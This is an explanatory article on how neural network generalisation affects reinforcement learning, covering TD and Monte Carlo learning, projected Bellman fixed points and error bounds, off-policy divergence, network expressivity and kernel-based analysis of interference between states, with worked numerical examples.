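# How Neural Network Generalisation Shapes What Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Learn

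## Value functions, learned targets and neural networks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent observes a *state* (such as a board position or the pixels of a game screen), takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and arrives in a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, written $\pi$. The aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, and the agent is not told which actions are right. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent the parts of this process that are too large to list, usually an estimate of future reward and often the policy too. A network trained on some states also produces estimates for all the others, and how it does so affects both the agent's final estimates and its behaviour.

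Most algorithms give less weight to later rewards. They multiply each reward by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay, and the discounted sum $G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ is the *return*. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$.

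### Values on a short chain

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates these definitions with three states in a row, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, and two actions, up and down. Moving down from $s_3$ ends the episode with a reward of 1. Moving up from $s_1$ also ends the episode, but that move and all others have a reward of 0. The best policy is to always move down. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values under that policy are 1 for $s_3$, 0.9 for $s_2$ and 0.81 for $s_1$. Moving up from $s_2$ is worth only about 0.73, because the agent must then come back. With $\gamma = 1$, both moves from $s_2$ are worth 1 because the agent can still reach the goal either way, so the values don't show which move is better.

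Each value on the chain follows from its neighbour's: $0.9 = 0 + 0.9 \times 1$, and $0.81 = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.9$. The general form of this relation is the Bellman equation,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that $\pi$ takes there. For the best possible policy, $\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$ replaces $Q^\pi(s',a')$. The gap between the two sides, for an estimate that is not yet right, is the *Bellman error*. Only the true value function has zero Bellman error at every state and action. There is also a simple way to reach it when the rewards and transitions are known: put any guess into the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess, and repeat. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$.

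An agent usually has only samples of experience. Monte Carlo learning waits until the episode ends and moves the estimate towards the return the agent actually received:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[G_t - V(s_t)],$$

with $\eta$ the learning rate. Temporal-difference (TD) learning waits a single step and fills in the rest of the return with the current estimate for the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)].$$

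The bracket is the *TD error*, and using an estimate inside the target in this way is *bootstrapping*. Q-learning applies the same idea to the best policy, whatever policy gathered the data:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)].$$

On the chain, with $\eta = 1$ and all estimates starting at zero, Monte Carlo learning gets all three values right after one direct walk to the goal. In the textbook's run, Q-learning learns from the first episode only that moving down from $s_3$ is worth 1. The second episode carries 0.9 back to $s_2$, and the third carries 0.81 back to $s_1$. But bootstrapping has lower variance, since a full return adds up many random rewards, and it can learn before an episode is over.

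### From a table to a network

So far each estimate has had its own entry in a table, and updating one entry doesn't change the others. With a table, Q-learning provably converges to $Q^*$, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. But a table doesn't work for camera images, because almost every state the agent meets is new. A neural network computes $V_w(s)$ or $Q_w(s,a)$ from a description of the state, using the same weights $w$ for every state, and training changes those weights.

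A deliberately poor approximator shows the effect of sharing. Suppose the estimate for state $s_i$ in the chain is $w \times i$, where $w$ is a single weight. If $w$ starts at 0, one update at $s_3$ with target 1 and learning rate 0.1 raises it to 0.3, and the estimates for the three states become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A table would have moved $s_3$ to 0.1 and left the others at zero. The shared weight orders all three states correctly after an update at only one of them. But no $w$ gives the correct values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 together. For example, $w = 0.81$ is exact at $s_1$ but gives 2.43 at $s_3$.

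For any differentiable approximator the TD update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,[r + \gamma V_w(s') - V_w(s)]\,\nabla_w V_w(s).$$

The gradient $\nabla_w V_w(s)$ gives the direction in weight space that raises the estimate for $s$. The target $r + \gamma V_w(s')$ also depends on $w$, but the update treats it as a constant, so it is called a *semi-gradient* update. Differentiating the squared TD error in full would add a term that moves the estimate for the next state towards the estimate for the present one. The present estimate should instead move towards the target, because the new information comes from the reward and the next state.

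The extra term does damage even when the values are stored in a table. Suppose state A leads half the time to B, which always gives a reward of 1, and half the time to C, which always gives 0, with no discounting. The true values are ½, 1 and 0, but estimates of ½, ¾ and ¼ have a smaller average squared TD error (1/16 against 1/8), so full gradient descent settles on those. Randomness in the transitions causes that failure, but Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, found a related one on standard benchmarks. They compared a method that adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation with one that holds the target fixed. On a million transitions gathered by the policy being evaluated, the first method reached a lower Bellman error but a larger error in the values. Holding the target fixed has drawbacks too, because the update no longer descends any single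 objective and can diverge with a network.

### The parts of a deep reinforcement learning agent

The deep Q-network (DQN), a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games from screen images, added two components to Q-learning that remain common. A *replay buffer* stores past transitions and supplies random batches of them for training, so each transition is used many times and consecutive training examples are less alike. A *target network* is an older copy of the value network that computes the bootstrapped target. Algorithms either update this copy periodically or maintain it as a moving average of the value network's weights. The semi-gradient treats the target as fixed during one gradient step, and a target network keeps it fixed or nearly fixed over many steps.

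An agent also needs a rule for choosing actions from its value estimates. A *greedy* policy picks the action with the highest estimate. An *epsilon-greedy* policy picks that action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks at random, so that the agent keeps exploring. Both depend only on which estimate is highest. With two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the action with the higher estimate has probability 0.95 whether the estimates are 8 and 2 or 5.05 and 4.95. When they are 5.05 and 4.95, an error of about 0.1 is enough to reverse the choice, and errors like this can lead to poor final policies.

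*Policy-gradient* methods skip this step and adjust the policy's own parameters $\theta$, making an action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. *Actor-critic* methods combine the two approaches: one network, the actor, chooses actions, while another, the critic, estimates values. In the version that Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the actor's update is

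$$\Delta\theta = (G - V_w(s))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $G$ may itself end in a bootstrapped estimate. An action becomes more probable if things went better than the critic predicted. The critic's mistakes therefore reach behaviour through the size and sign of this update, without any search for the highest value.

### Inductive bias and capacity

More than one function usually fits the data equally well, and a learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer some of these functions over others. The most common bias in function approximators is towards smoothness. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) write in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that most schemes rely on states with similar observations having similar values. This does not always hold. In MountainCar, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back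 and forth to climb a hill, the value function of a good policy is smooth over much of the state space but jumps sharply elsewhere.

Hessel and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any built-in choice that shapes what the agent learns, such as clipping rewards to a fixed range or repeating each action a set number of times. A bias that helps on one family of problems may be wrong for another. They replaced several such choices, tuned for Atari, with components that adapt during learning. The adaptive agent stayed competitive on Atari, and on 28 continuous control tasks, with no further tuning, it did much better than a comparable agent that kept the Atari settings.

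The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines *capacity* as the range of functions that a model can fit. The single-weight model of the chain has very little capacity. If the true value function lies outside a model's range, the approximator is *misspecified*. Capacity in this sense is a property of the architecture and doesn't determine whether training will reach a given function in the time available. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore defines target-fitting capacity separately, as how well a network can reach new targets from its present weights with a limited amount of optimisation. For example, two networks may both output zero everywhere, one because its last layer's weights are zero and the other because its hidden units are all stuck at zero. The first will adapt to new targets far more easily.

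### Three senses of generalisation

Researchers in this field use "generalisation" to mean at least three different things, and a network may do well at one and badly at another.

Within training, generalisation means the effect of an update at one state on the estimates for other states the agent also visits. This effect is called *interference*, whether it helps or harms. The jump from zero to 0.6 at $s_2$ in the single-weight example is interference.

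A different problem arises when an agent learns from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour, in which some actions never occur in some states. The network still outputs values for those actions, and a bootstrapped target may well use them, even though no observed reward directly corrects them.

Lastly, generalisation can mean performance in environments the agent did not train in, such as new levels of a video game. Researchers usually measure this as the gap in average return between the training and test environments, so it concerns behaviour, not the accuracy of any estimate. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, distinguishes two versions of such a test for machine learning in general. Either the same process generates the training and test data, or the process has changed in between. If it has changed, any guarantee needs assumptions about the change.

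Lyle and colleagues point out that an agent can generalise to new observations only if updates at training states change its behaviour at states it has not seen. This influence between states is also the main source of instability in TD learning. Storing a separate value for each state in a table removes this instability but also prevents generalisation.

### What selects the learned value function

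Two different situations leave the learned value function undetermined. In one, many functions agree with the data. Fujimoto and colleagues give a minimal example with two states, no reward anywhere, and a dataset containing a single transition, from $s_0$ to $s_1$. The true values are both zero, but an estimate of $C$ for $s_0$ and $C/\gamma$ for $s_1$ has no Bellman error on the dataset for any number $C$. Complete data would remove this freedom only if training drove the error to zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 100 to every true value gives a Bellman error of just 1 at every state.

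In the other situation, no value function the agent can learn fits the data, so it has to accept larger errors in some states to be more accurate in others. What determines which value function the agent learns when many fit the data, or when none does?

What a network learns depends partly on what it can represent. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, observe that this is barely a constraint in some popular benchmarks. An Atari game takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while an agent that plays it may have over a million parameters, which take up more than 4,000 kilobytes. Young and Sutton expect future agents to face environments much larger than themselves.

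How updates spread between states matters even when the network has spare capacity. In the earlier two-state example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and both estimates starting at 5, a table never updates $s_1$, so its estimate for $s_0$ settles at 4.5, where the TD error is zero but the estimate is wrong. With the same data and update rule, an approximator that treats the two states as identical lowers both estimates at every update, so both shrink to the true value of zero. Sharing helps here because the two states have equal true values, but it would force an error if the values differed.

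Finally, the learned value function depends on when training stops. After one episode on the chain, Q-learning had learned a value for $s_3$ but not for the states before it. Deep reinforcement learning agents are nearly always in a similar intermediate position, because the policy and its targets change before the network has finished fitting the old targets. Young and Sutton argue that large networks may face much the same trade-offs as small ones, because in practice nobody fully optimises the evaluation of a policy, and the result then depends on how the approximator generalises.

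## Which value function a network of limited capacity settles on

A misspecified approximator has some error whatever its weights are, and training only moves that error between states. Where the error ends up depends on how often each state occurs in the data (the visitation distribution) and on the learning rule. Monte Carlo and TD learning reach the same values in a table, but they generally settle on different ones when the approximator is misspecified.

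### One weight for two states

Suppose every episode starts in state A, which gives a reward of −1 and leads to state B. B gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values are $-1 + 0.9 \times 1 = -0.1$ for A and 1 for B. The approximator has a single weight $w$ and outputs $w$ for both states.

Monte Carlo learning moves $w$ towards the observed returns, −0.1 from A and 1 from B. Each state occurs once per episode, so $w$ stops moving on average when the two errors cancel:

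$$(-0.1 - w) + (1 - w) = 0, \qquad w = 0.45.$$

This estimate is 0.55 too high at A and 0.55 too low at B. The root-mean-square error is 0.55, and no other $w$ gives a smaller error.

In TD learning the target at A is $-1 + 0.9w$, because the estimate for B is also $w$. The target at B is still 1, since nothing follows it. The balance is now

$$(-1 + 0.9w - w) + (1 - w) = -1.1w = 0, \qquad w = 0.$$

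The error is $\sqrt{(0.1^2 + 1^2)/2} \approx 0.71$. More data wouldn't reduce it. The shared weight makes the estimate for B too low, bootstrapping carries that error into the target for A, and the update at A then lowers the shared weight further.

### Projection and the TD fixed point

Let $\mu(s)$ be the share of updates that happen at state $s$, and measure the size of a function by $\|f\|_\mu^2 = \sum_s \mu(s) f(s)^2$. The *projection* of $f$, written $\Pi f$, is the representable function closest to $f$ by this measure. Monte Carlo learning with a linear approximator, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features, moves its estimate towards $\Pi V^\pi$. In the example, the representable functions are the pairs $(w, w)$, and the projection of the true values $(-0.1, 1)$ is $(0.45, 0.45)$.

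TD learning aims at a solution of the *projected Bellman equation*,

$$V_w = \Pi\,(r + \gamma P V_w),$$

where $P$ averages over the possible next states. The right-hand side takes one Bellman step, which usually leads outside the representable functions, and then projects the result back. A solution is a *TD fixed point*. In the example, a Bellman step turns the estimates $(0, 0)$ into $(-1, 1)$, and the projection of $(-1, 1)$ is $(0, 0)$ again.

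*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proved that TD learning with a linear approximator converges to this fixed point if the agent updates on the states it visits while following the policy. The proof covers TD($\lambda$), a family of methods whose targets blend bootstrapped estimates with observed returns. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is the TD learning above, and at $\lambda = 1$ it has the same solution as Monte Carlo. For the two states the fixed point is $w = 0.9\lambda/(1.1 + 0.9\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ gives about 0.29.

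### How much accuracy TD can lose

The TD fixed point can't be arbitrarily bad when the data come from the policy being evaluated. The classical bound, due to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, is

$$\|V_{TD} - V^\pi\|_\mu \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\,\|\Pi V^\pi - V^\pi\|_\mu.$$

The norm on the right is the smallest error of any representable function. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor in front of it is 2.29, while the actual ratio in the example is $0.71/0.55 \approx 1.29$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is about 7.1.

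The proof is short. On-policy, the next states follow the same distribution $\mu$ as the current ones, so averaging over next states cannot make a function larger. A Bellman step therefore shrinks the distance between two value functions by at least the factor $\gamma$, and projecting them cannot increase it. Since $V_{TD}$ and $\Pi V^\pi$ are what one Bellman step and a projection make of $V_{TD}$ and $V^\pi$, the distance between them is at most $\gamma\|V_{TD} - V^\pi\|_\mu$. The error of a projection is also at right angles to the representable functions, so Pythagoras' theorem applies:

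$$\|V_{TD} - V^\pi\|_\mu^2 = \|V_{TD} - \Pi V^\pi\|_\mu^2 + \|\Pi V^\pi - V^\pi\|_\mu^2 \le \gamma^2\|V_{TD} - V^\pi\|_\mu^2 + \|\Pi V^\pi - V^\pi\|_\mu^2.$$

Rearranging gives the bound. In the example the equality reads $0.505 = 0.2025 + 0.3025$.

This comparison assumes unlimited data. With few episodes, the higher variance of Monte Carlo learning may leave it further from its own target than TD is.

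### Data from a different policy

The first step of that proof fails when another policy gathered the data. Suppose that policy seldom took the relevant action in B, so that 90 per cent of the usable transitions start in A. The table shows how the single weight changes with the share of updates at A.

| Share of updates at A | Best $w$ (Monte Carlo) | TD fixed point | TD error ÷ smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|
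| 10% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 0.01 | −4.21 | 12.8 |

Both true values lie between −0.1 and 1, yet TD converges to −4.21. B now makes up only a tenth of the data, so an error in its value has little weight in the projection. But B is the next state in nine tenths of the data, so that error enters most of the targets.

In general, the damage has no upper limit. *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (Kolter, 2011) gives an example with two states, each leading to either state with equal probability. The true values are 1 and 1.05, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The approximator outputs $w$ for the first state and $1.051w$ for the second, so $w = 1$ is almost exact. Raising $w$ by 1 raises the estimate for the first state by 1 but its target by about 1.015, so updates there raise $w$ further. At the second state, the estimate rises more than the target, so updates bring $w$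 back down. Under on-policy sampling, the second effect is larger. The two effects cancel when about 71 per cent of the samples come from the first state, and the error of the TD solution grows without bound as the share approaches that point.

Much work before Kolter's sought algorithms that converge off-policy. Kolter's example shows that convergence isn't enough, because the fixed point may be useless. Kolter proposes reweighting the samples until a Bellman step followed by a projection no longer enlarges any representable function. This restores an error bound, but a looser one that grows with the distance between the new weights and the on-policy distribution.

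### When no estimator does better

A large error at the TD fixed point might be the fault of TD, or the data might simply not contain enough information. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, separate the two for linear approximators. Their *approximation factor* is the learner's error divided by the smallest error any representable function has, with unlimited data. For least-squares TD (LSTD), which solves for the TD fixed point directly, they prove that the factor is at most

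$$\sqrt{1 + \left(\gamma\,\frac{\|\Pi P\|_\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2}.$$

Here $\|\Pi P\|_\mu$ is the most that averaging over next states and then projecting can enlarge a function. It tends to be large when common states lead to rare ones, as A leads to B in the last row of the table. The number $\sigma$ measures how far the LSTD equations are from having no unique solution, and it reaches zero at the critical mixture in Kolter's example. Either quantity can make the factor infinite even if the other is harmless. Amortila and colleagues then prove lower bounds showing that, when the ratio in the formula is large, there are problems on which no estimator improves on LSTD by more than a constant factor.

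One of their constructions shows why. In the first of two processes, state 1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, where the reward is always 0, so the values are 1 and 0. In the second process, each state gives a reward of 1 at random, half the time. The two states have identical features, and the data consist of single transitions, half of them from each state. The two datasets are therefore indistinguishable, with the same features before and after each transition and a reward of 1 in half the cases. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value in the second process is 5 everywhere, which the approximator can represent exactly. A learner that outputs 5 for the second process must also output 5 for the first, where the best constant is 0.5. Its error on the first process is then about nine times the smallest possible.

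If the learner can tell the states apart and the data cover all of them, the optimal factor is 1. The learner can work out the true values and project them, which would give 0.01 instead of −4.21 in the last row of the table, so the error in that row comes from TD. If the data cover every state but the learner can't tell some of them apart, and error is measured at the worst state, the best guaranteed factor is $2/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 at $\gamma = 0.9$. LSTD doesn't achieve this factor. An estimator can achieve it by first building a model of the transitions between feature vectors, but this takes many more samples.

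### Fixed points when the policy changes too

These results all assume a fixed policy. In Q-learning, the target contains a maximum over actions, so the policy being evaluated changes with the weights. In *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*, Lim and Lee (2025) study the linear case, where the projected equation may have no solution or several. They prove that a solution exists if, roughly, each weight's stabilising effect on itself exceeds the influence of all the other weights. A table meets this condition if every state and action keeps occurring. Even when a solution exists, it can produce a poor policy. With an epsilon-greedy policy, the number of solutions can depend on $\epsilon$. In one example, a larger $\epsilon$ creates a solution whose policy is optimal, but Q-learning cannot converge to that solution.

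How a method passes errors backwards also affects how much return the final policy loses. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2024) considers tasks of $H$ steps in which a linear function with few non-zero weights is within an error of $\epsilon$ of the optimal Q-function everywhere. One natural method fits the last step first, then works back to the start, using each fit as the target for the step before. Each fit can double the error it inherits, so the total can grow exponentially with $H$. Avoiding the doubling with this method would require trying nearly every action. The paper's algorithm instead keeps a separate set of candidate weights for each step and discards those with large Bellman errors. The resulting policy loses about $2H\epsilon$ of return, plus terms that shrink with more data and a finer search. No algorithm with a reasonable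 number of samples can do much better than order $H\epsilon$.

### Simple rules, complicated values

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that an environment with a very short description can have an optimal Q-function that no network of reasonable size can represent, even one much larger than that description.

The state in the construction is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Action 0 deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place left. Action 1 does the same and then adds $2^{-H}$, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. The reward is the first digit, minus a small penalty for action 1. If $H = 4$ and the state is 0.01100, action 0 leads to 0.1100 and action 1 to 0.1101. The extra 1 reaches the front three steps later and earns a reward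 there. The best policy therefore picks action 1 exactly when digit $H+1$ is 0.

For each action, the next state is a piecewise linear function of the current one with at most three pieces. But the best action depends on a digit far down the state's expansion, so it alternates many times as the state increases. The optimal policy has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, or 2,048 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and the optimal Q-function is a fractal. With a one-dimensional input, a network with one hidden layer of $d$ ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) produces at most $d+1$ linear pieces. Any policy that earns 92 per cent of the optimal return still has a number of pieces exponential in $H$. So no network with a fixed number of layers and a width polynomial in $H$ can achieve that return, whether it represents the policy or the Q-function.

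To find out whether such cases are rare, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with simple dynamics and a horizon of 10. In 8.6 per cent of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. With a generator designed to produce more fluctuation, 68.7 per cent had more than 1,000 pieces. They then trained agents on one environment whose optimal policy has 765 pieces and whose optimal Q-function has about 40,000. DQN did not come close to the optimal return, even with 16,384 hidden units and a million episodes. SLBO and MBPO, which learn a model of the environment but still train policy and value networks on it, also failed. Combining DQN's Q-function with a three-step lookahead search through a learned model gave nearly optimal returns.

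Dong and colleagues attribute DQN's failure to a lack of capacity, but another explanation is possible. A network of that width can represent a function with up to 16,385 pieces, which is too few for the exact Q-function but enough for wrong values that still favour the right action everywhere. Training towards value targets didn't produce such a function.

### Whether to learn a policy or a model instead

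The optimal policy in that construction is as complicated as the Q-function, so the construction is a reason to learn a model and plan with it, but not a reason to prefer a policy network. In other environments, the policy is much simpler than the value function. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes one where the state is a string of bits, each action flips two chosen bits, and only the all-zero string gives a reward. The agent can act well by flipping two of the ones at each step. The value function is harder to compute because the agent can reach the reward only if the number of ones is even, and logic circuits of fixed depth need exponential size to check that.

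Neural networks are more powerful than those circuits. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) point out that networks with a fixed number of layers can represent the value functions in Zhu and colleagues' main result. Feng and Zhong build a harder case, in which the state is a logic circuit along with the gate outputs computed so far. Each action computes one gate, provided its inputs are known, and the agent earns a reward if the final output is 1. The optimal policy only has to find a gate that is ready to compute. The value of the starting state depends on the final output of the circuit, and working that out is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the dynamics and the optimal policy, but they cannot represent the optimal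 Q-function unless a widely held conjecture about parallel computation is false.

This gap between policies and Q-functions doesn't exist in every environment. In another of Feng and Zhong's environments, the agent must decide whether a logical formula has any solution before it tries to find one, and there the optimal policy is as hard to represent as the value function. The dynamics can also be more complex than the Q-function because, as Dong and colleagues note, some parts of the state may be very hard to predict and have no effect on reward. Planning also takes time whenever the agent acts, and the computation needed for a naive search over two actions doubles with every extra step.

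Policy methods have also had a theoretical advantage, because their guarantees often require only that the approximation error is small on average over the states a policy visits, while most guarantees for value-based and model-based methods required it to be small everywhere. Li and Yang (2023) conclude in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* that, with a suitable algorithm, value-based and model-based methods also tolerate error that is small only in this average sense. These methods also need fewer samples, on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ to get within $\epsilon$ of the target performance, compared with $1/\epsilon^3$ for the best policy method in the paper's comparison.

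Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker than the theorems. Zhu and colleagues fitted networks to the dynamics, rewards and optimal Q-function of several simulated robots, and the error was consistently largest for the Q-function. Dong and colleagues found that planning four steps ahead helped considerably on a simulated humanoid but did little in simpler environments. They also tried robot-arm tasks and turning a cube in a simulated hand, but found no realistic environment whose optimal Q-function a sufficiently large network could not represent. Planning sped up learning on these tasks, but the ordinary value-based agent caught up with enough samples. This suggests the Q-functions were slow to learn rather than impossible to represent. For most current tasks, the expressivity results are a reason to consider planning, but they don't show that value networks lack the capacity to represent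 the optimal Q-function.

### What carries over from linear models to networks

The results on expressivity apply directly to neural networks, but they cover only which functions a network can represent, not which one training finds. The results on TD fixed points describe the outcome of training, but nearly all assume fixed features. With a nonlinear approximator, the representable functions form a curved surface, so a projection onto them need not be unique and the right-angle argument no longer works. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear approximator for which TD diverges even on-policy. They called it somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could fail in the same way.

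Agazzi and Lu (2019), in *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*, show that part of the linear theory carries over to *lazy training*. If a network's output is scaled up enough, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the targets, and the network behaves almost like a linear model whose features are its gradients at the start of training. When such a network has fewer parameters than there are states, on-policy TD converges to a local fixed point. The error of this fixed point is at most $(1-\lambda\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest achievable error, plus a term that vanishes as the scaling grows. For plain TD ($\lambda = 0$) at $\gamma = 0.9$, that factor is 10, which is looser than the linear bound's 2.29.

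The smallest achievable error in this bound is measured only over functions that small weight changes from the starting point can reach, and the whole network may be able to represent far better ones. So a network large enough to represent the true value function can still be misspecified in practice, and TD then distributes the error much as it would with a linear model. Agazzi and Lu also analyse the *mean-field* regime, a different scaling in which the weights move far enough for the features to change. Under technical conditions, every fixed point of TD in this regime is the true value function, but they could not prove that training reaches a fixed point.

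## How an update at one state changes the values of others

The linear approximation that holds throughout lazy training also holds for one small training step of any network. It gives a formula for how much an update at one state changes the value estimate for another.

### One gradient step

Suppose TD learning updates the estimate for state $y$, where the TD error is $\delta(y)$. The weights change by $\eta\,\delta(y)\,\nabla_w V_w(y)$. If the step is small, the estimate for any state $x$ changes by the inner product of this weight change with the gradient at $x$:

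$$\Delta V(x) \approx \eta\,k(x,y)\,\delta(y), \qquad k(x,y) = \nabla_w V_w(x)^\top\, \nabla_w V_w(y).$$

The function $k$ is the *kernel*. It is positive if the weight change that raises the estimate for $y$ also raises the estimate for $x$, and negative if that change lowers the estimate for $x$. In a table, $k$ is 1 when $x$ and $y$ are the same state and 0 otherwise. In the single-weight model of the chain, the gradient at $s_i$ is $i$, so $k(s_i, s_j) = i \times j$. For the earlier update at $s_3$, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a TD error of 1, the formula gives the same jump of 0.6 at $s_2$.

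When training covers many states, their contributions add up. With the estimates for all states in one vector $V$, the average update is

$$\Delta V \approx \eta\,K D\,(r + \gamma P V - V).$$

The bracket contains the TD error at each state. The diagonal matrix $D$ weights each error by how often training updates that state, and the matrix $K$ of kernel values determines how much the weighted error changes the values of other states. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) derives the same equation for Q-learning, with a maximum over actions in the target.

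For a neural network, $k$ is the *neural tangent kernel*. It usually changes during training because the gradients depend on the weights, but with suitable scaling it stays fixed in the limit of infinitely wide layers. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, give a normalised formula for this limit in fully connected ReLU networks. For inputs of length 1, the kernel depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for identical inputs. For inputs at right angles, the formula gives about 0.16 with one hidden layer and 0.23 with two, so an update at one input still changes the network's output at the other.

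### When the target moves faster than the estimate

Let state A lead to state B, and suppose that training updates only A. An update with TD error $\delta$ moves the estimate for A by $\eta\,k(A,A)\,\delta$. It also moves the estimate for B, and with it A's target, which changes by $\eta\,\gamma\,k(B,A)\,\delta$. The new TD error is

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \left[1 + \eta\,\big(\gamma\,k(B,A) - k(A,A)\big)\right]\delta.$$

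If $\gamma\,k(B,A)$ exceeds $k(A,A)$, each update widens the gap between the estimate and its target, and the next update is larger still.

A classic example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy uses a single weight $w$ to estimate the value of A as $w$ and of B as $2w$. All rewards are zero, so $w = 0$ gives the correct values. The gradients are 1 and 2, so $k(A,A) = 1$ and $k(B,A) = 2$, and learning diverges for any discount factor above 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting weight of $w = 1$, the first TD error is $1.8 - 1 = 0.8$ and $w$ rises to 1.08. Each later update also multiplies $w$ by 1.08, so $w$ is about 2,200 after 100 updates.

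Divergence in this example requires bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data together, a combination called the *deadly triad*. With Monte Carlo learning, the target for A is the observed return of 0, which doesn't change. In a table, $k(B,A)$ is 0, so an update at A doesn't change the value of B. If the data consist of whole episodes that end at B, every update at A comes with one at B, where the target is 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the update at A adds $0.8\eta w$ to the weight and the update at B subtracts $4\eta w$, so $w$ shrinks. For $w$ to grow, training must update A more than five times as often as B.

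With one trained state, divergence requires a longer gradient at B than at A, because an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. In the infinitely wide ReLU network above, all inputs of length 1 have gradients of equal length, so training on one such state can't cause divergence. Training on several states together still can. Suppose $A_1$ and $A_2$ both lead to B, and the kernel is 1 between each state and itself, 0.28 between $A_1$ and $A_2$, and 0.8 between either of them and B. If both have a TD error of $\delta$, a joint update raises each of their estimates by $1.28\eta\delta$ and the estimate for B by $1.6\eta\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, their shared target rises by $1.44\eta\delta$, so both TD errors grow. The estimate for B rises more than theirs because B is more similar to each trained state than they are to each other.

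### States that supply targets but never receive updates

In large problems, some states appear in the data only as the outcome of a transition. A theorem by Lyle and colleagues describes what happens to their estimates. Let $X$ be the states that training updates and $U$ the rest. With very small steps, the estimates follow

$$\frac{dV(X)}{dt} = K(X,X)\,\delta(X), \qquad \frac{dV(U)}{dt} = K(U,X)\,\delta(X).$$

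Both lines follow from the same weight change, which depends only on the TD errors at $X$. But where a trained state leads to an untrained one, the TD error includes the value estimate for $U$. Errors in the estimates for $U$ therefore affect training, which neither measures nor corrects them.

If $K(X,X)$ is invertible and the kernel stays fixed, the estimate for an untrained state $u$ at time $t$ is

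$$V_t(u) = V_0(u) + K(u,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,[V_t(X) - V_0(X)].$$

The value estimate at an untrained state is its initial guess plus a fixed weighted sum of the changes at the trained states. If A is the only trained state, the estimate for B moves by $k(B,A)/k(A,A)$ for every unit that the estimate for A moves. The target moves by $\gamma$ times this amount, so the estimates diverge if $\gamma k(B,A)/k(A,A)$ is above 1, which is the condition derived earlier.

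Lyle and colleagues illustrated this with 50 states in a circle. The policy always moves to the next state, and there is a single reward at state 25. They trained on states 1 to 40 only, so state 41 is the only untrained state whose predicted value TD learning uses as a target. The kernel decreases with the distance between states, at a rate set by a length scale. With a very short length scale, TD learning fitted the trained states and left the others at zero. With a length scale of 100 and $\gamma = 0.99$, TD learning diverged. Monte Carlo learning with the same kernel did not diverge, because it does not use predictions as targets. It predicted the untrained states better than the short length scale did, although it smoothed over the jump in value at the reward.

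### What a target network changes

With a target network, an update at A doesn't change the target for A until the algorithm next copies the weights. In the single-weight example with updates only at A, this slows the divergence without preventing it, as van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. If training fits each frozen target completely, it multiplies $w$ by $2\gamma$ between copies, or by 1.8 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

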